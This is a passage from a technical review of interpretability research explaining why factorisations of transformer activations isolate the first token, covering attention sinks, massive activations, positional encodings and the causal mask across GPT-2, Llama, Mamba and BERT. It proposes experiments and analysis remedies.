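where xᵢ is the normalised vector at position i. Multiplying these out gives four terms,

qᵢ·kⱼ = (xᵢW_q)·(xⱼW_k) + (xᵢW_q)·b_k + b_q·(xⱼW_k) + b_q·b_k.

The second and fourth terms are the same for every j, so softmax cancels them. The third, the query-bias term, depends only on the token that receives the attention. If it is large for some token, every later position attends more to that token, whatever the later position contains. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that this term is far larger at position 1 than elsewhere.

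To trace the term to its source, they defined the effective positional encoding,

EPEᵢ = MLP(pᵢ) + pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the position vector and MLP is the feed-forward block of layer 0. It approximates what the position vector contributes to the residual stream once that block has processed it. As a check, they ran real tokens through the block with and without the position vector and compared the difference with EPEᵢ. The median cosine similarity was above 0.82 at every position and above 0.99 at position 1. This check leaves out attention and normalisation. With both included, the median at position 1 was 0.76, so roughly two-fifths of the signal's squared norm lies in directions that the approximation misses.

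At position 1, the effective encoding has extreme values in channels 138, 378 and 447, each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean, so these three hold nearly nine-tenths of the variance across all 768 channels. The key computed from this encoding is strongly aligned with the query bias, while the keys computed from other positions' encodings point away from it.

Channel 447 does not reach about 3,000 until layer 2, but these results suggest that it already stands out after layer 0. This could explain the first-token factor that Alammar found in the layer 0 neurons for *Notes from Underground*. If layer 0 writes an unusual vector at the first position, its neurons must be active there in an unusual pattern, even if there is no massive activation beforehand. DistilGPT2 also has learned position vectors, so the same explanation could apply to it, though nobody has checked.

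Ran-Milo and colleagues then changed parts of the model while it ran. The last column of the table below follows from the causal mask and refers to the first token's row in the residual stream or the neurons.

| Intervention | Attention to position 1 | Share of baseline | Can it change the first token's own row? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.563 | 100.0% | – |
| Replace the first position vector with the second | 0.017 | 3.0% | Yes |
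| Swap the effective encodings of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 | 6.2% | Yes |
| Swap the raw position vectors at the same place in the model | 0.557 | 99.0% | Yes |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 | 17.5% | Yes |
| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 0.561 | 99.7% | Yes |
| Set the query bias to zero | 0.251 | 44.7% | No |
| Skip all feed-forward blocks | 0.283 | 50.3% | Yes |
| Zero the key weights for channels 138, 378 and 447 | 0.367 | 65.2% | No |
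| Zero the key weights for three random channels | 0.563 | 100.0% | No |

Setting the first token's embedding to zero leaves only its position vector. The sink hardly changes, so it doesn't depend on the token's identity. Replacing the first position vector with the second almost eliminates the sink, even though the first token can still attend only to itself. The causal mask alone is therefore not enough to produce the sink in GPT-2 small.

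The two swaps test which form of the positional signal matters. Let m₁ and m₂ be the outputs of layer 0's feed-forward block at positions 1 and 2, and let u₁ and u₂ be the directions of the two effective encodings, scaled to length 1. The swap measures the signal at position 1 as α = m₁·u₁ and then makes the replacements

m₁ → m₁ − αu₁ + αu₂ and m₂ → m₂ + αu₁ − αu₂.

The same α is used throughout, so the swap exchanges directions without changing the size of the signal. It reduces attention to position 1 to about the level expected if attention were spread equally. Using the directions of the raw position vectors instead has almost no effect, so later layers must rely on the processed form. The feed-forward block has already used the raw vector by that point, so this control doesn't show that the raw vector is unimportant.

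The random-channel control rules out a simpler explanation of the key-weight result, that deleting any three channels would weaken the sink. Some of the sink remains when the query bias is zero and when the feed-forward blocks are missing, so other parts of the model must contribute. With all the position vectors removed, the first token still gets about three times as much attention as it would if attention were spread equally. The causal mask may account for this, but GPT-2 without position vectors is processing inputs unlike those it was trained on.

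These experiments all measure attention, which can change without changing the first token's activations (last column of the table). The first token's attention weight on itself is 1 whatever its query and key are. Setting the query bias to zero therefore leaves the first position's residual vectors and neuron activations unchanged, even though it cuts attention to that position by more than half. A factorisation of the activations could change only through the rows for later tokens. Nobody has repeated these interventions and measured the effect on a factor.

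Gu and colleagues swapped position vectors at the input of GPT2-XL. They used texts made of one repeated token, so the words themselves gave no clue to position. Normally, 62.3 per cent of heads had a sink at the first token. After they swapped the first and fifth position vectors, only 1.4 per cent had a sink at the first token and 57.6 per cent had one at the fifth. Swapping the first and twenty-fifth vectors gave 9.4 per cent at the first token and 51.1 per cent at the twenty-fifth. The fifth token can attend to the four tokens before it, so in GPT-2 the first position vector can create a sink even where the causal mask doesn't isolate the token.

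### The causal mask in Llama models

The rotary encoding in Llama models changes only the attention scores, which depend on the distance between two positions,

score(i, j) = qᵢ R(j − i) kⱼᵀ / √d_h,

where R is a rotation matrix and d_h is the number of dimensions in a head. Adding 100 to every position number would leave all the scores unchanged. The distance from the first token to itself is zero, so its own row involves no rotation at all. A Llama model has to recognise the first token either from its identity or from the effects of the mask.

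*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025), a review, emphasises the mask but adds that research on sinks still lacks definitive answers.

The mask leaves a trace because attention averages. Suppose all value vectors are perpendicular with length 1, and each token attends equally to itself and everything before it. The head's outputs at the first four positions then have lengths of 1, 0.71, 0.58 and 0.50. The first token keeps its own value vector intact, while each later token gets a blend. (This applies to the early layers, before there is a sink with a short value vector.)

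Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, looked for this difference in Llama-2-7B. They fed the model random tokens and measured how much the averaged value vectors at each position in layer 1 varied between texts. Variation was by far greatest at the first position and fell sharply after it.

They then tested the mask by stopping the token at index 10, counting from zero, from attending to any earlier token, without restricting later tokens. That token became a new sink, and the same intervention also produced a sink in Llama-3-8B. This is good evidence that attending only to itself is enough to make a token a sink in these models.

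In another test, they left the mask alone and pushed the token's averaged value vector o away from the overall mean μ,

o′ = μ + λ(o − μ),

with λ above 1. The token again became a sink as λ grew. Multiplying the whole vector by λ did not have this effect. The two results differ only by (λ − 1)μ, so what matters is how far the vector departs from the typical one, and length alone isn't enough. Li and colleagues describe the cause as high variance, but variance is a property of many texts, and a single run of the model contains only one vector at each position. In a single run, the relevant property is probably that averaging draws the later vectors towards the mean while the first stays far from it.

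A row that differs in this way is also a natural candidate for a separate factor. Li and colleagues give some direct evidence from neuron 7890 in layer 1's feed-forward block, which has unusually large incoming weights. The neuron is extremely active at the first token, where the vector entering the block is closely aligned with its gate weights, and hardly active at later tokens. A factorisation of this layer's neurons should therefore isolate the first position, although Li and colleagues didn't run one.

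They also trained models with 152 million parameters in which each head's output is rescaled to a standard size before it joins the residual stream. The causal mask was still in place, but sinks largely disappeared. They also calculated the effective rank of the residual stream, which turns the entropy of the singular values into a number of components,

exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ),

where pₖ is the k-th singular value's share of the sum of all singular values. Averaged over layers and four training runs, the effective rank rose from 344 to 446. So the causal mask doesn't make an extreme first row inevitable. The result may seem to conflict with the λ test, where length alone didn't create a sink, but that test changed a finished model, whereas here the rescaling affected what the model learned.

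### Repeated tokens mistaken for a first token

If a Llama model recognises the first token by its lack of mixing, it should be unable to distinguish that token from others that avoid mixing. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) reported such a case in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, which investigates why a model asked to repeat a word many times eventually drifts into unrelated text.

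In LLaMA2-7B, the heads of layer 0 tend to have nearly perpendicular queries and keys for the same token, so a token tends to attend to other tokens more than to itself. The causal mask lets the first token attend only to itself, so each head outputs that token's own value vector. After this attention block, the gate input of a single neuron in layer 0's feed-forward block, number 912, perfectly separates first tokens from later ones. As in GPT-2, the neurons can therefore distinguish the first position in layer 0, before any massive activation exists, but in LLaMA2-7B the signal comes from the mask.

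A long run of identical tokens breaks this detection method. Suppose a BOS token precedes the repeats, and a head's softmax gives it 50 times the weight of each repeat. BOS gets 83 per cent of the attention after 10 repeats, but less than 5 per cent after 1,000. The rest goes to the repeats' value vectors, which are identical and so average to the same vector. The head's output at the last repeat is then almost what it would be if that token had attended only to itself. Yona and colleagues prove that, as the number of repeats grows, the last one's vector converges to the vector that token would have if it were the whole input.

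It took about 450 repeats in LLaMA-1 7B, 1,000 in LLaMA2-7B, 1,200 in Mistral 7B and 4,000 in Llama 3 8B for the repeated tokens to acquire extremely long residual vectors and attract attention. Setting a few neurons to zero shortened the vectors of both the BOS token and the repeats. In LLaMA2-7B, these neurons included number 7890 in layer 1, which Li and colleagues also describe. A factor built around this neuron would probably be strong at the first token and again late in a long run of repeats.

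This account doesn't explain why repeating "Another", "bit" or "dust" didn't produce sinks in LLaMA2-7B. Yona and colleagues also say the behaviour they found in that model's first attention layer was unique to it. Other models may detect the first token differently, even if their later layers amplify it in a similar way.

Gu and colleagues prove that when a text is one token repeated, with no BOS token, every position has the same residual vector at every layer in models with rotary encoding or no positional encoding. All the embeddings are equal, so all the value vectors are equal, and any weighted average of them is that same vector. The feed-forward block therefore receives the same input at every position, and the same reasoning applies to the next layer.

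On such texts, the residual stream and the neurons therefore each form a matrix with identical rows, which one factor with equal strength at every position fits exactly. This leaves nothing for a first-position factor to fit, even though the causal mask is still there. Consistent with the proof, Gu and colleagues found no first-token sink in any head of Mistral 7B, LLaMA2-7B or LLaMA3 8B on these texts. GPT-2's position vectors keep the rows different, so its first-position factor could remain.

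In *Attention Needs to Focus*, Fu, Song and colleagues (2026) compared five models on repeated tokens. GPT-2 kept its sink, but Llama 2 and Bloom lost theirs. Bloom uses ALiBi, a penalty on attention that grows with distance. On ordinary text, Transformer-XL has its sinks at punctuation and other special tokens. It can attend to stored vectors from an earlier block of text, so a token at the start of a block usually has earlier context available and the mask doesn't isolate it.

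The fifth model, gpt-oss, kept its sink, although it uses rotary encoding. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the learned number b in its softmax. Ignoring the rotation, n identical tokens with score z together receive

n·exp(z) / (exp(b) + n·exp(z))

of the attention. If b equals z, this share is 1/2 at the first position, 2/3 at the second and 3/4 at the third. The outputs then differ in size even though the value vectors are identical, so the mask leaves a trace that ordinary softmax would not.

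### Models that learn under different conditions

Removing positional encodings from a trained GPT-2 shows what that model depends on, but not what a model would learn if it never had them. Gu and colleagues tested the latter with their Llama-like models of about 60 million parameters. They also changed the first tokens of the training texts.

| Change to training | Heads with a sink at the first token | Heads with a sink at the second token |
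|---|---|---|
| None (rotary encoding) | 18.18% | – |
| No positional encoding | 20.35% | – |
| ALiBi | 20.78% | – |
| Learned position vectors, as in GPT-2 | 33.13% | – |
| Random first token | 27.03% | – |
| Random second token | 20.99% | – |
| Random first and second tokens | 1.98% | 14.08% |

A model without positional encodings still develops a sink at the first token. It can presumably use the causal mask instead, whereas GPT-2's later layers learned to respond to a signal from the first position vector. Learned position vectors have the highest figure among the encodings in the table, perhaps because they give the model a simple way to label the first position. However, one small model of each kind is weak evidence for a ranking.

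The mask doesn't fully determine the sink's position, though. When the first two training tokens were random, the sink moved to the second, even though only the first is limited to attending to itself. Gu and colleagues also let the first five tokens attend freely to one another, which removed the mask's asymmetry among them. The model still had one sink token with a massive activation, but it could be any of the five.

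They also limited attention to a moving window of recent tokens, so a token far into the text could attend only as far back as the oldest token in its window. The sink still stayed at the true start of the text. This fits the idea that a token's own lack of context matters more than being the earliest token another position can attend to, because the window's oldest token had already mixed with tokens before it.

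### When the token's identity matters

In models with rotary encoding, the identity of the first token also matters little. Gu and colleagues found that replacing natural text with random strings reduced the share of heads with a sink at the first token from 92 to 90 per cent in LLaMA2-7B, from 99 to 91 per cent in LLaMA3 8B and from 97 to 75 per cent in Mistral 7B. Guo and colleagues note that a token other than BOS can become the sink when it comes first.

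A token's identity can matter more if training makes that token predictable. When Gu and colleagues put the same fixed token in the second or third position of every training text, the sink moved to that token. Fu and colleagues extended this experiment to later positions. The fixed token became the sink when it was near the start, for example at position 2. When it was at about position 16 or later, the first token was the sink instead.

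The causal mask may explain the limit. Tokens before the fixed one can't attend to it, so more tokens need another sink as it moves further into the text. When a model is trained with a BOS token at the start of every text, that token's identity and position are both fixed, so ordinary inputs can't show which one the model relies on.

Token identity also affects sinks at later positions, such as those at full stops in Llama 2. A factor that responds to both the first token and a full stop would be hard to explain by position alone, but Alammar reports that his factors respond only to the first token.

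### Mamba and BERT

Mamba models have no attention blocks, but they do process text in order. Each channel carries a running state h along the text,

hₗ = Aₗhₗ₋₁ + Bₗxₗ, with h₀ = 0,

where the factors Aₗ and Bₗ depend on the current token. The first state therefore contains only the first token, much as the causal mask ensures in a transformer. The output at a position can be written as a weighted sum of the current and earlier tokens, and researchers treat the weights as a hidden form of attention.

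In *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics*, Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026) studied a simplified model in which each token is a vector of length 1 that changes continuously with depth. Each vector x turns towards or away from another vector y according to the part of y perpendicular to x, which is y − (y·x)x. The first token depends only on itself, and this expression is zero when y = x, so the first token stays where it is while the later tokens move. Under further assumptions, such as a symmetric matrix of interactions and the same step size in every channel, they prove that almost all starting arrangements end with every token at either the first token's vector, x₁, or its opposite, −x₁.

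Nguyen and colleagues also examined Falcon-Mamba-7B, a trained model. They sampled 200 of the 4,096 channels in each layer and found that the share with a sink at the first token rose with depth, and that the first token dominated in the last layers. But Ran-Milo and colleagues cite earlier work on Mamba in noting that some architectures have little or no sink, so it is unclear how general the finding is.

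This kind of attraction, even if it is general, makes a first-position factor less likely. If all the tokens end up along the first token's direction, the first row no longer stands out, and one component fits the whole text.

BERT has no causal mask, so every token, including the first, can attend to the whole text. Gu and colleagues still list BERT among the models with attention sinks, so a sink doesn't require the mask. But BERT's first token is always the special classification token and always has the same position vector, so a factor at that token could reflect either its identity or its position.

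BERT also has a separator token, which marks the end of a passage and so appears at different positions in different texts. If a factor followed separators across positions, that would suggest it depends on the token's identity. The classification token normally comes first, so an analyst would have to put an ordinary word there, or move the classification token elsewhere, and see whether the factor follows the token or stays at the first position.

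## Which experiments on the factors would separate the explanations?

After nearly all the interventions described so far, researchers measured attention, vector length or singular values. To explain the first-position factor, a researcher has to change something about the first position, factorise the new activations and see where the factor now appears. No published study seems to have done this with NMF, semi-NMF or independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for components whose strengths are statistically independent. A few published factorisations come close to doing so.

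### Factorisations that come close

*TASTY* (2023), a paper on predicting how much time and memory a program needs, applied NMF to the feed-forward neurons of CodeBERT, a BERT-type model for program code. One component was closely associated with both the start and end tokens of the input, so it isn't a first-position factor. It probably reflects the identity of these special tokens, which seems to matter much less in GPT-2. Another component was closely associated with declarations such as "public class". The paper also compares factorisations with three and eight components, and across layers, but it warns that NMF can give dissimilar results from one run to the next.

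*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the closest refit, which used PCA. It computed the first component's share of the variance on up to 128 texts, with and without the first position of each text.

| Model (texts of up to 128 tokens) | All positions | Without the first position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.66% | 3.89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no BOS token added | 98.24% | 91.25% |
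| Gemma 2 2B, no BOS token added | 8.79% | 8.69% |

In GPT-2, the dominant component depends almost entirely on the first positions, which make up at most 128 of 9,811 rows. In Llama 3.1 8B, other positions must also contribute heavily to the dominant component, so it isn't a first-position factor. Refitting PCA without the first positions measures how much PCA depends on them, but it can't separate the explanations, because leaving out a row removes its factor, whatever the cause.

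Three other papers each contain part of a useful test. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) fed each token in the vocabulary to GPT-2 and a LLaMA model as the first token, and found that the long vector at this position also occurs with tokens other than BOS. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) repeated a PCA after scaling every vector to length 1, to check whether the result depended on length, though it studies truth rather than position. *ICA Lens* (2026) plots the strength of ICA components along sentences. In its example, a financial component stays near zero in a sentence about a library and becomes active around "bank", "deposit" and "cash" in another. Such a plot would reveal a first-position component.

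The easiest way to get new evidence might be to rerun the semi-NMF study by Shafran and colleagues, whose code is public, and sort the factors by their strength at the first token of each sentence. They built their training data from 200 generated sentences on twenty topics.

### Ten tests and what they predict

The predictions below are derived from the arithmetic and the mechanisms in earlier sections, not from experimental results. Except where noted in the table, they are for NMF with k factors on the feed-forward neurons of GPT-2 small.

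| Test | What the explanations predict | Closest published work |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale all positions to equal norm | If the factor needs a long row, it disappears or appears only at a larger k. If an unusual direction is enough, it stays. | *Falsehood and Impossibility*: PCA, not about position |
| Vary k and the random seed | A dominant row has a factor from k = 1. A moderately distinctive row gets one at a larger k, with most seeds. An accident of the starting guess comes and goes with the seed. | Alammar: two and five factors. *TASTY*: three and eight |
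| Factorise each layer separately | Neurons that create or remove the massive activation give a factor in layer 2 and near the end. The direction it leaves behind gives one from layer 3 on. The position vector or the mask can give one in layer 0. | Alammar: layer 0 only. *TASTY*: CodeBERT layers |
| Lengthen the text | A very long row keeps its factor. A moderately distinctive row needs a larger k as other patterns repeat. | None for factors |
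| Put many texts in one matrix | The position vector or the massive activation gives one factor for all first tokens. Word identity gives several. The mask could give either. | *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*: PCA |
| Prepend a token | If position or the mask matters, the factor moves to the new token. If the word matters, it stays with the word. | Gu and colleagues: sinks and massive activations |
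| Change the first word | If position matters, the same neurons make up the factor. If the word matters, they change. | *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry*: vector length |
| Swap the first position vector with a later one | If the vector matters, the factor moves with it. If the mask matters, it stays in first place. | Gu and colleagues, Ran-Milo and colleagues: attention |
| Remove layer 2's feed-forward output at the first position | If later layers need the massive activation, their factor disappears. If earlier signals are enough, it stays. | Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues: entropy in LLaMA3 8B |
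| Compare models with and without sinks | If training for sinks produces the factor, it is weaker or absent without them. Otherwise it stays. | Several groups: sink rates and vector sizes |

The ablation needs layer-by-layer results because only layers after layer 2 can lose their factor. Layer 2's neurons act before the block's output is removed, so the activation matrices for layers 0 to 2 don't change. Removing the whole output also deletes more than the massive activation, so a second run should change only channel 447, setting the block's contribution there to its average at other positions. Other models may need more than one ablation. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that where massive activations develop in several stages, removing one stage only partly reversed the fall in entropy, while removing all of them reversed it completely.

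A comparison between models is harder to interpret because the models differ in all their weights. Dial's 2025 article *the curious case of the bos token*, the source of the modified GPT-2 described earlier that keeps its sink without a massive activation, provides another useful pair, the published GPT-2 small and a version he trained further. The further training reduced the largest activation at the first position from about 3,000 to 1,000. If that value accounts for most of the vector's length, the squared norm fell to about a ninth. A factor in the neurons that depends only on the vector's direction should have survived the change.

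Training checkpoints could show which effect comes first. In Pythia 410M and 6.9B, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues saw long first-token vectors, low entropy and sinks emerge together at around step 1,000, so checkpoints won't easily separate those three. But if a first-position factor were already present in the neurons at step 500, it could form without a fully developed sink or a massive activation.

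### Prepending a token

Suppose factorising the activations for "The cat sat down" gives a factor that is active only at "The". We can put another token, such as a line break, in front of the sentence and factorise the five rows of activations. The factor follows the first position if it is now active at the line break and not at "The", and it follows the word if it stays at "The".

The new token should go directly into the list of tokens, because retyping the text could put a space before the old first word, which would make it a different token.

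If the filler is GPT-2's end-of-text token, which can serve as a BOS token, the factor could move to it because of the token's identity. An experiment can check for this by using several fillers, including ordinary words, and by also placing the end-of-text token in the middle of a text. If the factor appears there too, it would be responding to the token.

The filler shouldn't be a copy of the first word, because in a Llama model without a BOS token the two copies would have the same activations and share a factor. GPT-2's position vectors should prevent this, although Dial says in a reply to a comment on his article that he didn't specifically look for the repeated-token effect in GPT-2.

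Prepending a token can separate the effect of the word "The" from the effect of its position, but even a clean result can't separate the effect of the position vector from that of the causal mask. The prepended token receives the first position vector and is also the only token that can't attend to anything earlier, so "The" loses both properties at once.

### Giving every position the same norm

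If the first position's factor disappears when every row is rescaled to the same norm, the first row's original norm was probably necessary for that factor. Recording the norms beforehand would show whether the first row is shorter than average, in which case rescaling would increase its norm. A more controlled version rescales only the first row, to the median norm of the others.

A factor that survives rescaling the rows to equal length is harder to interpret, because an extreme activation also changes a row's direction, which rescaling doesn't undo. Suppose an ordinary row is (3, 3, 1) and the first row is (3, 3, 40) because the third neuron is extremely active there. Scaled to the length of the ordinary row, the first row becomes about (0.3, 0.3, 4.3). It still points mostly along the third neuron, and its cosine with the ordinary row is only 0.33.

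The analyst can expose this by capping each neuron's activation at the first position at the highest value that neuron reaches elsewhere in the text. In the example, the first row becomes (3, 3, 1), the same as the ordinary row, and the factor disappears. If the factor survives both rescaling and capping, it doesn't depend on extreme values and must come from an unusual combination of individually ordinary activations.

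For a table that joins several layers, the analyst should rescale each layer's part of the row separately. If whole rows were rescaled instead, one layer with extreme activations would still dominate the first row's direction and hide what the other layers contribute.

### Swapping position vectors in GPT-2

This test keeps the words and the causal mask in place and exchanges two position vectors at the model's input:

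x₁ = e₁ + p₅ and x₅ = e₅ + p₁.

The first token is still the only one that can't attend to anything earlier, but the fifth now has the vector that normally marks the start. If the factor moves to the fifth token, the vector is enough to produce it. If it stays at the first, the vector isn't necessary, and the mask or the word must be responsible. If it appears at both tokens, either cause is sufficient, and if it appears at neither, both may be needed together.

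The swap has to happen at the input. Ran-Milo and colleagues swapped raw vectors after layer 0's neurons, so their experiment can't test the factor that Alammar found in those neurons. Their code is public, and moving the swap to the input should be a small change.

Any swap gives the model an input it wasn't trained on, so the factor might disappear because of general disruption. Swapping the fifth and sixth vectors instead would control for this. If the first-position factor doesn't change, the effect of the main swap is specific to the first vector. Texts made of one repeated token, like those Gu and colleagues used, would also rule out word identity as the explanation, but the result would need checking on ordinary texts.

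Computing a new factorisation after the swap also changes the neuron patterns, which makes it hard to compare factors before and after. The swap alters later tokens too, because they attend to the two modified ones. If those tokens become harder to fit, the new factorisation may use the first row's factor for them instead, even if the first row has barely changed. To check this, the analyst can keep the neuron patterns from the unmodified run and compute the best non-negative strengths for the new activations. If the old first-position pattern is still strong at the first token but the new factorisation has no such factor, the first row has changed little and lost its factor because the other rows changed.

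### What Alammar's two runs already imply

Alammar's experiment on a counting sequence is a small version of the test that varies k. He found a separate factor for the first token with five factors but not with two. If the algorithm came close to the best fit both times, these results set upper and lower limits on how distinctive the first row was.

The upper limit on the first row's length is easiest to calculate if that row shares no active neurons with the others. In that case, its squared length can't have exceeded the second-largest squared singular value of the other 33 rows, or it would have had its own factor at k = 2. Those rows belong to 16 numbers and 17 commas. If they all had length 1, and the numbers shared one pattern and the commas shared another perpendicular to it, that squared singular value would be 16, so the first row could be at most four times as long as an ordinary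 row. If the two patterns had a cosine of 0.8, the limit would fall to about 1.8 times. Considerable overlap is plausible, since the number and comma factors shared many neurons.

The lower limit comes from applying the condition for a separate factor, r ≥ E(k − 1) − E(k), to the five-factor run.

Together, the limits suggest that the first position is distinctive in the neuron activations but, unlike in the residual stream, doesn't dominate their total squared norm. They also roughly quantify the earlier argument against a few extremely active neurons, since such neurons could easily have made the first row ten times as long as the others.

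But the inference is fragile because it rests on one text, one seed and one small model. If the first row overlaps with the others, it could be longer than the limit, because a compromise pattern can absorb part of it. This may have happened in the counting sequence, where the first token is a number and the number factor could have absorbed part of its row. A different starting guess might also have isolated the first token at k = 2.

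Alammar's other examples vary the first word and the length of the text, as some of the tests do, but they hold nothing else fixed.

### A small replication on GPT-2 small

A replication could start from the 300 texts of 40 tokens each that Ran-Milo and colleagues released. Ten texts each of English, mathematics and code would be enough for separate factorisations, and all 300 could go into one matrix for the batch test. The replication should also run Alammar's counting sequence through GPT-2 small and DistilGPT2, to connect the new results with the old ones.

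| Choice | Setting |
|---|---|
| Activations | Feed-forward neurons, negative values set to zero as in Ecco |
| Layers | Each of the 12 separately, then all 12 joined (36,864 neurons) |
| Number of factors | 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 10 |
| Starting guesses | Ten random seeds and one NNDSVD start |
| Scaling | None at first, then equal norms |

For the 30 separate texts, this makes 25,740 factorisations without rescaling, most of them on matrices with only 40 rows. Ecco can record the activations, but it fixes the seed, so passing the matrix directly to scikit-learn is simpler. Ecco's iteration limit may also be too low. Shafran and colleagues needed an average of 3,325 iterations from random starts on Llama 3.1 8B, although they used semi-NMF and a different algorithm. Their three kinds of starting guess gave similar average scores for recognisable topics, but the factors themselves may have differed.

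"Active only at the first token" needs a number. For a factor with strengths s₁ to s_T, one can define its concentration as

C = s₁² / Σᵢ sᵢ², summed over all T positions.

C is 1 if the factor is active only at the first position and 1/T if it is equally strong everywhere. C doesn't depend on how the analyst scales the patterns. In the made-up factorisation of "The cat sat down", NMF factor A has C = 1 and factor B has C = 0.07. The first SVD component has C = 0.78.

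With 40 positions, 0.9 is a reasonable threshold for a first-position factor. If the other 39 positions each have 5 per cent of the first one's strength, C is 0.91. But C is also 0.9 if a single other position has a third of the first one's strength, so the highest strength outside the first position should be reported alongside C. Comparisons between texts of different lengths need care, because C falls as positions are added at the same relative strength. With 300 positions, 5 per cent at each of the others gives C = 0.57.

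A factor can be concentrated but unimportant. To measure its importance, the analyst removes it, refits the remaining strengths at the first position, and divides the squared error there by the row's squared norm. In the made-up example, removing factor A leaves 76 per cent of the squared norm at "The" unexplained (40.5 of 53 units).

The same scores are needed for every other position, to test whether the first position gets its own factor at a smaller k than most others do. With 40 factors and 40 rows, each position could have its own factor, so finding one for the first position means little if k is large. The results should also be reported separately for fits whose error is within 1 per cent of the lowest found, because a poor local minimum can hide a factor or produce a spurious one.

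If the inference from Alammar's counting sequence is right, few texts should have a first-position factor at k = 2 in the matrix of all layers, and many should have one by k = 5 or 10. Such a factor at k = 2 in most texts and with most seeds would instead mean that the first row dominates the neurons. The single-layer results could still differ, because a row that dominates in layer 2 may be much less prominent once the matrix includes the other eleven layers.

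## How should an analyst treat the first position?

Most people who factorise activations are studying something other than the first position, such as which neurons respond to pronouns or commas. They still have to deal with the first-position factor, whatever its cause. The factor is not an error, because the row it describes really is unusual. It causes problems when the analyst overlooks or misreads it.

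### What goes wrong if nobody notices

If one of ten factors is used for the first position, nine remain for the rest of the text. In the earlier notation, this raises the error on the other positions by E(k − 1) − E(k). The increase can be large at k = 3, but it probably matters little at the 100 to 400 factors that Shafran and colleagues used.

A bigger risk is misreading a first-token factor as evidence that some neurons use the first token while the model processes the rest of the text. A factor's strength at "The" only measures how active its neurons were when the model processed "The", not whether the model uses "The" when it processes "sat". Alammar's description of one of his factors as "focusing on the first token" could suggest the wrong reading.

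Summary measures can mislead more easily than factors because they don't show which position produced the value. Suppose the activation matrices of two 35-token texts have the same first row, with a norm of 3,000. All their other rows have a norm of 100 and are perpendicular to the first row and to one another.

| Measure | With the first position | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Top component's share of the squared norm | 96% | 3% |
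| Entropy of the singular values (natural logarithms) | 0.28 | 3.53 |
| Average norm | 183 | 100 |
| Cosine similarity between the two texts' average vectors | 0.96 | 0 |
| Average cosine similarity between positions in one text | 0 | 0 |

The two texts have nothing in common after the first token, yet their average vectors are almost parallel. The last measure is safer because cosine similarity ignores length. Shafran and colleagues chose cosine similarity over a dot product to score their factors for a related reason. A dot product also depends on the lengths of the activation vectors, which would have made their methods harder to compare on one scale.

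Entropy measurements have already caused some confusion. According to Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, Skean and colleagues reported in 2025 that entropy falls sharply in a model's middle layers, and suggested that the model was discarding unnecessary information. But these layers also produce some of the best vectors for comparing texts, which is odd if so much information is lost. In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, the entropy bound that follows from Theorem 1 almost equals the measured entropy. The length of the first row therefore accounts for nearly all of the drop, and the other positions may have lost little information. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still interpret the middle layers as a stage of compression. Computing the entropy without the first row would better test whether the other tokens' vectors are compressed.

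### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|
| Leave the first row out of the fit | The factors no longer describe the first token |
| Rescale every row to the same norm | Almost inactive positions count as much as active ones, and an unusual direction can still get a factor |
| Subtract each position's mean | This takes many texts, removes every average effect of position and creates negative values, which rules out plain NMF |
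| Remove the extreme channels | Every other position loses those channels too |
| Use a robust loss | Other rare patterns, such as a name that occurs once, may also lose their factors |
| Keep the factor and label it | The rest of the text has one factor fewer |

Leaving out the first token's row is usually the best default. The analyst runs the model on the whole text, records the activations and deletes the first row just before factorising. This doesn't change the other rows, because the model has already computed them. If the text starts with a BOS token, the analysis loses no words. With GPT-2, the analyst can put the end-of-text token in front of the text and delete its row, although this moves every word one position later.

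Dropping the first row isn't enough for every model. In the PCA comparison described earlier, leaving out the first positions removed GPT-2's dominant component almost completely but barely weakened the one in Llama 3.1 8B. Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations at punctuation and some common words in Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2. For such models, a norm threshold is safer. For example, an analyst could leave out every position whose norm is more than ten times the median and list the tokens this removes.

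Keeping the factor makes sense if it is clean. To check this, the analyst can fit k factors to all the rows and k − 1 factors to the rows without the first. If the first-position factor is separate from the others, the remaining k − 1 factors should be nearly the same in both fits. If they differ, the first row has been distorting the other patterns, and a label won't fix that. (With NMF, both fits need several starting guesses, because the difference could otherwise come from the algorithm.)

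The effect of removing a channel depends on whether the analyst removes it before or after layer normalisation. The made-up first token from earlier has 3,000 in channel 447 and 3 in each of the other 767 channels. If the analyst removes channel 447 from the raw residual stream, the remaining row has an ordinary length of 83. If the analyst removes it after layer normalisation, the first position is almost erased, because the remaining row has a length of only about 1, compared with nearly 28 for an ordinary later token.

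Removing the channels with massive activations also leaves outlier features, which are channels with large values at many tokens. These could still influence a factorisation. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none was in a channel with massive activations. The channel numbers apply only to the residual stream, so an analyst factorising feed-forward neurons would first have to find out which neurons are extreme.

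### Separating position from context

Subtracting each position's mean goes further than the other remedies, because it is meant to separate everything that depends on position from everything that depends on the text. The formula h = μ + posₜ + ctx_c + resid, introduced earlier, comes from Song and Zhong's *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*. They applied it to the residual streams of GPT-2, BERT, BLOOM and Llama 2, using 6,400 text samples for their main measurements.

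In GPT-2, the positional vectors posₜ form a smooth, often spiral curve that occupies about 11 dimensions, and the context vectors ctx_c cluster by source document. The two are nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.05 on web text, where chance would give about 0.1. Subtracting the positional part from GPT-2's activations should therefore remove little information about topic. In Llama 2 the similarity is 0.19, so the separation is less clean.

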